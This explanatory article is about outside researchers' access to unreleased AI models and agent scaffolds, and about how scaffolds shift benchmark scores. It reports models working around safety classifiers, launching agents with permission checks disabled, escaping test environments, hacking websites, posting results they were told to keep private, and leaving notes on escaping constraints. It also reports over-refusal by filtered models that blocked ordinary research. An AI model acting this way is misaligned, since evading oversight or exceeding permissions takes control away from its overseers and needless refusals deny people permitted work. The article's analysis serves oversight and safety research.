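# Guaranteed researcher access to unreleased AI models and the agent scaffolds that extend them

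## What are unreleased models and agent scaffolds, and who outside the labs wants access to them?

Large language models are programs that learn to predict and produce text from very large amounts of it. The companies that build the most capable ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, often have a stronger model in-house than any they sell. An unreleased model is a model or model version that its developer has trained and may already be using but has not offered to the public. Staff usually run such models inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. This turns the model into an agent, a system that can work through a task in many steps. Researchers outside the companies want to examine or use both the models and the scaffolds, mostly for safety reasons, but they can usually do so only when a company agrees.

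### From training to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 after training it in the usual order. In pretraining, the model learned to predict text. Its *System Card* (2026) lists the training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant that behaves as the company wants, which includes refusing some requests.

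During training, engineers save copies of the model, usually called checkpoints, though Anthropic calls them snapshots. These copies matter to outsiders because someone who has only the finished model cannot see when in training a behaviour appeared.

The developer also keeps a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It is used mainly to measure what the model can do, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. When Anthropic tested whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained version refused, so only the helpful-only version produced a usable result. That version fell well short of being able to run such a campaign unaided. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did better on Anthropic's influence test, scoring in the range the company associates with its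 second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

Before a model is released, the lab's staff use it for work that can include coding, research and building the next model. This is called internal deployment. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models helped its engineers finish otherwise infeasible software migrations during prerelease testing. Internal use also carries risks. While staff were using the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring caught it working around safety classifiers (filters that block risky exchanges) and, very rarely, launching further agents with permission checks switched off. Such events made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal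 of its own.

Some models remain unreleased for months, or permanently. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied Anthropic's internal research for eleven weeks in 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), refers to three unreleased models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

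A model can be released to the public with some of its abilities blocked. Anthropic released the final 5.1 model in two forms with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A researcher with an ordinary Fable account therefore cannot observe everything the weights can do.

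### Scaffolds and elicitation

A language model on its own only produces text. Suppose a programmer asks a simple coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, sends the model the request and a list of available actions: read a file, change a file, run a command. The model responds with a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the error message to the next prompt. The model then outputs a command to read the file where the error arose and, once the scaffold supplies the contents, writes a correction. The scaffold saves the correction and runs the tests again. This repeats until the tests pass or the compute budget runs out. If the record of earlier steps grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold shortens it. The scaffold lets the model repair the program rather than only suggest a fix, without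 changing the model's weights.

METR (2024) said a scaffold for testing should at least let the model reason in writing before it acts, give it a command line whose output it can see, and provide some way to handle tasks too long for its memory. METR published a few basic agents like this but expected the labs to have significantly better ones, for example with stronger web browsing or more computation behind each action. If so, an outsider who receives only the model has less to work with than a lab employee.

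Elicitation is the effort to get the best possible performance from a model through prompting, scaffolding, extra computation or further training. METR's guidelines give three reasons for it. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one with open weights, may train it further. Users of a popular product will try many prompts and tools that no tester thought of. And an evaluator may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail particular tests while keeping the underlying skill.

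In practice, elicitation means separating spurious failures from real ones. If the scaffold cuts off the instructions by mistake, or the model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, METR counts the failure as spurious and tells evaluators to fix it. A failure counts as real if the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical idea and an honest attempt at improvement doesn't help. Telling the two apart takes judgment, and METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". A test score is therefore best read as a lower bound on the model's ability, and how far the true ability exceeds it depends on the tester's effort and tools.

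### Who is asking

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and check companies' safety claims. One evaluator, METR, is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use, as Boston 25 News reports in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Apollo Research looks for models that might covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio focuses on biological risk. Evaluators want to see a model before release, or while staff are already using it, because later findings cannot affect the decision to release it. They also ask for versions with the safeguards off and for the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

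A second group studies how models work. Interpretability researchers, for instance, try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so a chat window is of little use to them. For *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager surveyed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers. They found that lack of access frequently limits research, and that the kind of access people need varies greatly between research areas. Interest also extends beyond computer science. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues for letting academic researchers, including social scientists and ethicists, study industry's models under controlled conditions.

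Other safety researchers want to use unreleased models more than examine them. They would use them to write code, run experiments and look for flaws in other systems. They argue that internal models already speed up the companies' work, so safety research done with older tools will fall behind. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's speed does not carry over to a whole company.

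METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. This supports the argument better than the polls do, but it concerns employees who have the company's computers and data, and an outside group might gain less. Such a group would also need more access than an evaluator, who can finish a test in weeks, because a research team that relies on a model needs it every day.

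Government testing bodies differ from nonprofit evaluators in that a state can pass a law giving itself the right to test. The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, does much the same work as a private evaluator, but its results feed into public policy. In late 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, running without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, broke in on all 12 attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to take outdated systems offline.

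### How outside testing began

Most of today's arrangements are based on structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let other people use it there instead of giving out copies. This was meant to keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation while still allowing safe uses. The developer deliberately keeps control, restricting what users may do and preventing them from modifying or reverse engineering the system. Outside researchers were subject to this control when they later asked for more access than ordinary customers had.

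The first well-known tests came soon after, in early 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team was then called ARC Evals and later became METR. In a report on agents built from the two models, it judged it highly unlikely that casual users could bring these versions close to being able to survive and spread on their own, at least without further training. It also noted that the quality of scaffolding and prompting made a significant difference.

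Many people took these tests for audits, and METR later asked them not to. The team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and there was no formal expectation that the results would influence a release. Its access was also too limited for a reliable judgment. OpenAI had supplied early versions of GPT-4 and no means of training them further. The version it released could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and both improvements affect the abilities ARC was testing. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require tests of the final model, with ARC doing its own training.

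In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager applied the idea of structured access specifically to research. They recommended a "research API", an interface that would let outsiders' programs query a company's model in ways ordinary customers cannot, with only as much access as each study needs.

Critics complained in 2024 that in practice the labs were hardly using external evaluators at all, and that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. Google DeepMind was a partial exception. It gave a few outside groups several weeks with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn the safety filters down or off. In the same debate, someone suggested a rule that once ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. The labs would publicly agree to the rule. If it became law, a government-approved auditor would take METR's place.

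That August, the US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release, as SC Media reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Companies now grant much more access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

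### Consent or guarantee

All of this access is discretionary, meaning that the developer decides who gets it, to which model and for how long. Access would be guaranteed if a law or binding rule required the developer to grant it to anyone who met certain conditions, whether or not the developer liked the applicant. Even generous access can be discretionary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, but each could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out.

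The UK's AI Security Institute can test only the models it receives. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed that body, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Only American organisations had the model at that point, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, so the decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Two months later, the institute did test the next version before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

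Companies have reasons to want a veto over who gets access to their unreleased models. Every additional person with access increases the risk that a model or trade secret will leak, and outside testers take up staff time. But a company that picks its own examiners can leave out the ones it expects to be difficult. A guarantee would take that choice away from the company, and whoever drafted it would have to decide who qualifies, which of a model's many versions they may use, and whether access includes the company's own scaffold.

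## Why is access to released models not enough?

Outside researchers can already buy access to any model a company sells. There are two independent arguments for giving them more. The first is that a model can do harm before release, so researchers who see only released models test them too late. Events in 2026 bear directly on this argument. The second is that if company staff work with much stronger models than anyone else has, safety researchers elsewhere will fall behind. This argument still depends largely on a forecast.

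### Harm before release

Carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials before they sell a product, because the main danger is to the people who use it. AI companies' safety policies mostly followed this pattern, with testing shortly before public release. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this works poorly for powerful AI, because a company can endanger the public just by possessing a model or using it in-house. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might secretly misuse the model, or the model, working as an agent, might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights off the company's hardware. METR pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong precautions long before anything is deployed. It also noted that training is harder to undo than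 use, because switching a model off ends the risks of use, but someone can still steal the weights for as long as they exist.

Much of this was conjecture in January 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed two incidents. In one, models without guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model that had been told to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) points out that the public could use neither version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. OpenAI apparently disclosed the second incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and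 in the meantime it had celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

Many people inside the companies worry more that a model could subtly bias the experiments that shape its successors, either deliberately or by taking an instruction too far. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code, which gives a model the opportunity to do this. Small distortions are hard to catch because nobody knows the right result in advance. The closest Transformer comes to offering evidence is a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

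Letting outsiders in would not necessarily remove these risks. METR wrote that testing before release does little about theft. An earlier test wouldn't stop a thief either, though it would tell the company how well it needs to guard the weights. An outside test of a helpful-only model could show what a malicious employee might do with it, but not whether anyone was doing it. METR's 2025 recommendations therefore went beyond access to include better security, monitoring of internal use, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure of safety measures so that independent experts could examine them. METR still considered testing before release necessary but insufficient.

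### When to test, and which version

Findings that arrive after release come too late to affect it. Findings about internal risks should likewise come before staff start using the model widely, and METR wanted companies to have tested for dangerous abilities by then at the latest. If companies schedule tests around release dates, some models will never be tested. Anthropic told Axios in August 2026 that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. But staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

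One way around this is to test models on set dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined the best internal models that the four companies had between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not a release was coming.

Senior scientists at two of these companies have since also proposed checking models earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should agree on how to evaluate very capable models and challenge their safety cases (the evidence-based arguments that they are safe) by the time anyone first uses them. His reason was that new abilities appear at points no one predicted. He wrote that he didn't know what abilities the next step in pretraining would bring, and that OpenAI might not be testing for them. His proposal leaves open whether outsiders would challenge the safety cases. The Chinese technology site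 IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, favours outside auditors based inside the companies and a delay in internal deployment before a frontier model helps to build its successor.

Even when a model reaches the public, safeguards may hide some of its abilities, as they do with Fable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it would release Astra broadly, the company said the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first.

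The same problem affects research on whether AI can speed up AI development, because the first public version of Claude Fable also had safeguards on that subject. In the comments on Cleo Nardo's forum post *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a METR employee wrote that always working under those safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring such abilities. Another participant said Apollo Research had no version of Fable without them. OpenAI had been more forthcoming with METR, which said publicly that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails before release.

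Developers can object that tests of unfinished models are misleading. The early GPT-4 that ARC tested in 2023 was weaker than the version OpenAI released, so a reassuring result from a checkpoint may not hold for the product. An alarming result may also disappear with later training. This is a good reason to test the final version again before deciding whether to release it. It matters much less for internal deployment, because the version staff are using is the one that can do harm, even if it is unfinished. Model 2 may never have a public version that researchers could test instead.

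### Don't developers already test their own models?

AI companies test their own models and have more data about them than any outsider, but several of their tests have stopped being informative. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model already scored too near the top of most of the company's autonomy tests for them to register further gains, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains. Six months later, the company had the same difficulty with Model 2 and wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports.

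For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, a trigger for further precautions. Someone with only the released models would have had little basis for raising that disagreement.

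Some of Anthropic's lapses were simpler. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its previous rating for that category of risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

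The company published each failure itself, and Mowshowitz, who disputes much of the report's reasoning, still came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic. The record shows that a capable and fairly candid developer missed basic faults for months, though not that self-testing is a sham. A less candid developer might not have told anyone about the faults.

Even when outside researchers have access, readers must still take much of the result on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of the company's research, although METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing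 exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would show others how to go faster. He also said that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture.

Another objection is that wider access spreads dangerous abilities. Early testing often means running the strongest models with their safeguards reduced, and some of the incidents of 2026 happened in such tests. Anthropic's incidents took place in environments that other organisations ran. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has therefore asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber protections to follow new practices. The risk is a serious reason to have few testers and better containment, but a weaker reason to keep all tests in-house, since the break-in at Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's own testing.

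### How far ahead are the internal models?

The further internal models are ahead of public ones, the less outsiders can learn from the public ones, and the gap may be large. Business Today's summary of an Axios report of 24 November 2026 describes unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more capable than their public counterparts. The Axios report is based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. These are the impressions of unnamed insiders, but mathematical results give them some support. *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from an unreleased Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of problems. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future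 frontier models for internal use only. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic's own figures for Model 2 are more modest and harder to interpret. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz equates that to about a month of progress, and guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and put little effort into many general skills. The researcher test may also be noisy, since Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, higher than the Mythos 5 that replaced it. Model 2's lead seems to have been real but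 uneven, and largest in the work that matters most for building the next model.

OpenAI has published figures based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower values mean better prediction. On OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that the groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's accompanying graph as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

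The practical importance of that gap is uncertain because perplexity reflects only pretraining. Kaplan showed that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same value, about 0.904, although o1 scored 142.5 on the AECI and GPT-4o scored 127, IT之家 reports. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, less than o1.

The clearest harm from seeing only public models may be that outsiders misjudge the pace of progress. The Indian Express reports that METR, using benchmark scores alone, estimates Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could also mean that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate never changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that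 the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, so a well-informed outsider could guess correctly. The latest internal data also moved the central estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, well within the margin of error. But the data made it much harder to deny that any acceleration was happening, and a government deciding how quickly to prepare would want to know that.

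### The argument from model access parity

Nardo's post, published on 1 July 2026, is mainly about working with the models and much less about studying them. "Model access gap" is Nardo's term for the difference between what lab employees can use and what outsiders can use, and "model access parity" means that this gap is small. The outsiders include evaluators, forecasters, academic groups, grantmakers, and people working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Nardo leaves aside the general public and rival AI companies, whose access raises other issues.

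Nardo expects philanthropists to have billions of dollars to spend on making the arrival of very advanced AI go well, and expects AI labour to be the most promising thing to spend it on. If the models they can pay to use are much worse than those inside the labs, the same money buys much less work.

Nardo lists five causes of a gap, starting with the one likely to matter most:

1. Non-release: the company never offers its best models publicly, or gives them only to selected partners such as the military.
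2. Deployment lag: the company releases a model, but its staff have had it for months.
3. Safeguards: outsiders get the model with refusals and filters that staff don't face.
4. Cost and rate limits: outsiders can't afford to run the model as much as staff do, or the company caps their use.
5. Elicitation: staff can fine-tune the model and build scaffolds for their own tasks, and outsiders can't.

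The best-known part of the argument concerns the lag between internal and released models. Nardo took projections from the AI Futures model, which forecasts how AI might speed up AI research. A speed-up of 84 means software research and development goes 84 times as fast as it would without AI help. The columns for outsiders show the speed-up they would get from a model three or six months older than the best internal one.

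| Date | Stage of AI in the forecast | Insiders | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Outsiders, 6 months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | Automated coder | 2.8x | about 2x (uncertain) | about 1.5x (uncertain) |
| February 2029 | Matches top human experts | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

In February 2029, insiders would have about nine times the speed-up of outsiders who were three months behind. By May, the same lag would give insiders 20 times the speed-up. Nardo concludes that equal access might be worth more than giving outside organisations ten times as many staff.

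A fixed lag becomes a greater disadvantage over time because the speed-up's growth rate rises in the forecast. If U(T) is the speed-up from the best model at time T and δ is the lag, the disadvantage of being behind is the ratio U(T)/U(T − δ). If U doubled every three months indefinitely, outsiders three months behind would always have half the insiders' speed-up, whether the insiders were at 4 or at 400. But reading the table diagonally gives speed-ups of 3.3 in August 2028, 9 in November, 84 in February and 1,700 in May, so the speed-up grows by a factor of roughly 3, then 9, then 20 in successive quarters. This is what Nardo means by superexponential progress.

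These numbers are projections from a model of events two or more years away, and a modest error in the assumed growth rate would change the later rows enormously. Nardo put question marks on the outsiders' figures for 2028 and warned that the table probably overstates the gap, since much outside work, such as policy or conceptual research, would gain less from AI than software does. An outside group without a company's computers and data might not get 84x even from the same model.

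The disadvantage of delayed access is more certain than its size. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a three-month lag already leaves researchers roughly as far behind as a six-month lag used to. Polls of Anthropic staff offer a crude present-day counterpart to the table. According to The Indian Express, the staff who put their productivity gain at about 12 times had reported about half that with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These polls are weak evidence, but taken at face value, they suggest that being one generation behind currently cuts the productivity gain by about half.

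### Have the lags really grown?

Nardo acknowledges that delays before public release were short until 2026. Successive models differed little, so working with the public one for a few extra weeks did not hinder researchers much. Mythos Preview changed this. The Decoder reports that 130 Anthropic employees, surveyed internally in March 2026, gave a median estimate that the model multiplied their output by four, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. On 1 July, Nardo still expected a public release of models at that level "in the coming weeks", a lag of over three months. The companies with early access were mostly technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure, and included few of the groups on Nardo's list.

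Nardo expected lags to keep growing, because governments would get more involved and stronger models would need more vetting. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in August to slow the release of Astra, which fits that expectation.

AI companies face strong commercial pressure to keep releasing better models. One commenter asked how they could otherwise keep their revenue growing exponentially. Nardo answered that they might rely on revenue from Mythos-level models for a while or find other income, but put the chance that this would be the last widely available generation at only about 10%. The commenter seems closer to correct so far, because Anthropic has since released two further versions of Fable and OpenAI has released Astra. Long delays therefore seem more likely than a complete end to public releases. On Nardo's figures, however, delays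 alone would create a large gap.

### Safeguards, cost and who does the work

The sharpest disagreement under the post was about safeguards. Nardo had guessed that they wouldn't contribute much to the gap, having seen no safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work. But one commenter said cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on AI control, which develops ways to keep a possibly untrustworthy model from doing harm, even with the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A strategy researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the consequences of advanced AI, said Fable blocked ordinary work such as reviewing documents "reasonably often". Another person found that Fable refused to help with anything involving pretraining, even on toy models, and stopped using it for such work, partly because they feared it might silently give worse answers.

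These are anecdotes from Fable's first days, and they don't all agree. Another interpretability researcher had used about two million tokens on small models, some with unusual designs, without being blocked. He suggested that some refusals came from switching models mid-conversation. Still, the complaints show that a public release can leave people who study dangerous behaviour without full access, since their questions resemble the ones the filters are meant to block. Nardo thought that identity checks could solve this if it became a serious problem. Companies already ran vetting programmes for cybersecurity work, but one participant knew of no equivalent for AI research.

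Nardo thought philanthropic funding could probably cover the cost if labs sold their best internal models to outsiders without a markup. This depends on donors having invested well and on labs having computing power to spare.

Another commenter made a case for parity that doesn't depend on the table. They argued that only one company will be in the lead when safety work matters most, so most safety researchers, including those now at the other big labs, will be outside it. Even inside that company, management might restrict the best model to a small group. The tools for giving outsiders safe access would also help a company that no longer wanted to rely on trusting every employee. The commenter thought a company could admit about one outsider for every five employees with access without increasing the risk much. That ratio is a guess, but it helps answer the fear of spreading dangerous abilities,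 because parity for a few hundred vetted people is a much smaller step than public release.

Nardo places elicitation last among the five causes. Nardo argues that labs presumably tune their internal models well for their own tasks, and that enough of that skill should carry over to other people's work. An outsider with the same model would then gain little from the labs' techniques. Nardo offers no test of this. If the labs' scaffolds make a model much more capable, outsiders could have the same weights on the same day and still be well behind.

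## How much can a scaffold change what a model can do?

Changing only the scaffold has altered a model's test score by anywhere from no detectable amount to more than 40 percentage points. Much of that range comes from scaffolds that impair a model, for example by discarding its earlier reasoning. Once a scaffold does the basics well, making it more elaborate has often added little to scores on standard tests, though it can still change the cost a great deal. Extra attempts and computation help most where success is easy to check.

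### The action loop and its tools

The simplest scaffold in wide use, ReAct, is the basic loop of action and result. METR (2026) compared it with three more elaborate designs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is also a single loop, but it has a better tool for editing files and much longer instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code has a main loop that can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. In METR's own Triframe, before every action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several subagents propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one.

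A loop that lets a model respond to its errors also lets a failing run continue for a long time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 642 tasks from real software projects. In a study of three models, the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model output as the median successful run. A scaffold therefore needs a good rule for when to stop, and a loop designed for one setting can work poorly in another. People mostly use Codex interactively, but in METR's fully automated tests, GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs by offering further help when there was no user to respond.

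Tools determine which actions the loop can take, but more tools aren't always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. One likely reason is that each extra tool takes up room in the prompt and gives the model another chance to choose badly.

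Tools suited to the task can greatly improve a model's performance. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for another model response. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the time and cost savings are unlikely to be due to luck.

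Tools also break. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used a language model to search some of the logs. On two benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call. On three benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. An evaluator who looks only at the scores would count all of those failed tasks against the model.

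### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 comparison

When the record of a long task grows too long for the model to process, the scaffold can cut the oldest part or replace it with a summary (called compaction). The scaffold also affects whether the model's reasoning from one step is available at the next. If it isn't, the model may have to work out the same things again before every action.

The clearest measurements of a scaffold's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds and describes them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests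 and compacts long conversations.

ARC Prize has since tested two newer models in the same way, and Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an earlier pair of scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI itself produced the higher score.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard scaffold | Reasoning kept, context compacted |
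| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% for $26,098 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 54.9% for about $5,500 | 98.2% for about $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% for about $24,200 | 100% for about $4,100 |

GPT-6 Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter in the cases it solved in both scaffolds. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. With so little reasoning to preserve, most of that gain presumably came from the fuller record of the game.

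The adapter is better described as removing a handicap that the standard scaffold imposes on these models than as giving them a new ability. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, if the tester reports them and their cost. The adapter relies on such settings, so OpenAI has no private advantage here. But an outsider who ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard scaffold in July would have measured about a fifth of OpenAI's score with the same model.

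The gap is even wider for Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports that the model scored 99.95% in its scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This comparison is looser than the one for Astra because the vendor is reporting a result for its own product.

Memory matters outside games too. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when its scaffold used compaction to keep relevant information through a long run. Compaction goes wrong when the summary drops a detail the model needs later. Written plans can also cause problems. Claude Code's instructions encourage the model to keep to-do lists, and in one of METR's tests Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that its solution was poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, then submitted it anyway.

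### Retries and self-checking

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the scaffold detects every failed step and lets the model retry it once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of completing the task then rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

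Real gains are smaller because that calculation assumes perfect detection and independent attempts. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds on the first try, d the share of failures that the scaffold detects, and r the chance that a retry works. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dr. If the scaffold detects only half the failures, the chance of finishing ten steps is about 57%. If retries also work only half the time, because the same misunderstanding often ruins both attempts, it falls to about 46%. That removes most of the benefit, and the formula doesn't count correct steps that a faulty check makes the model redo.

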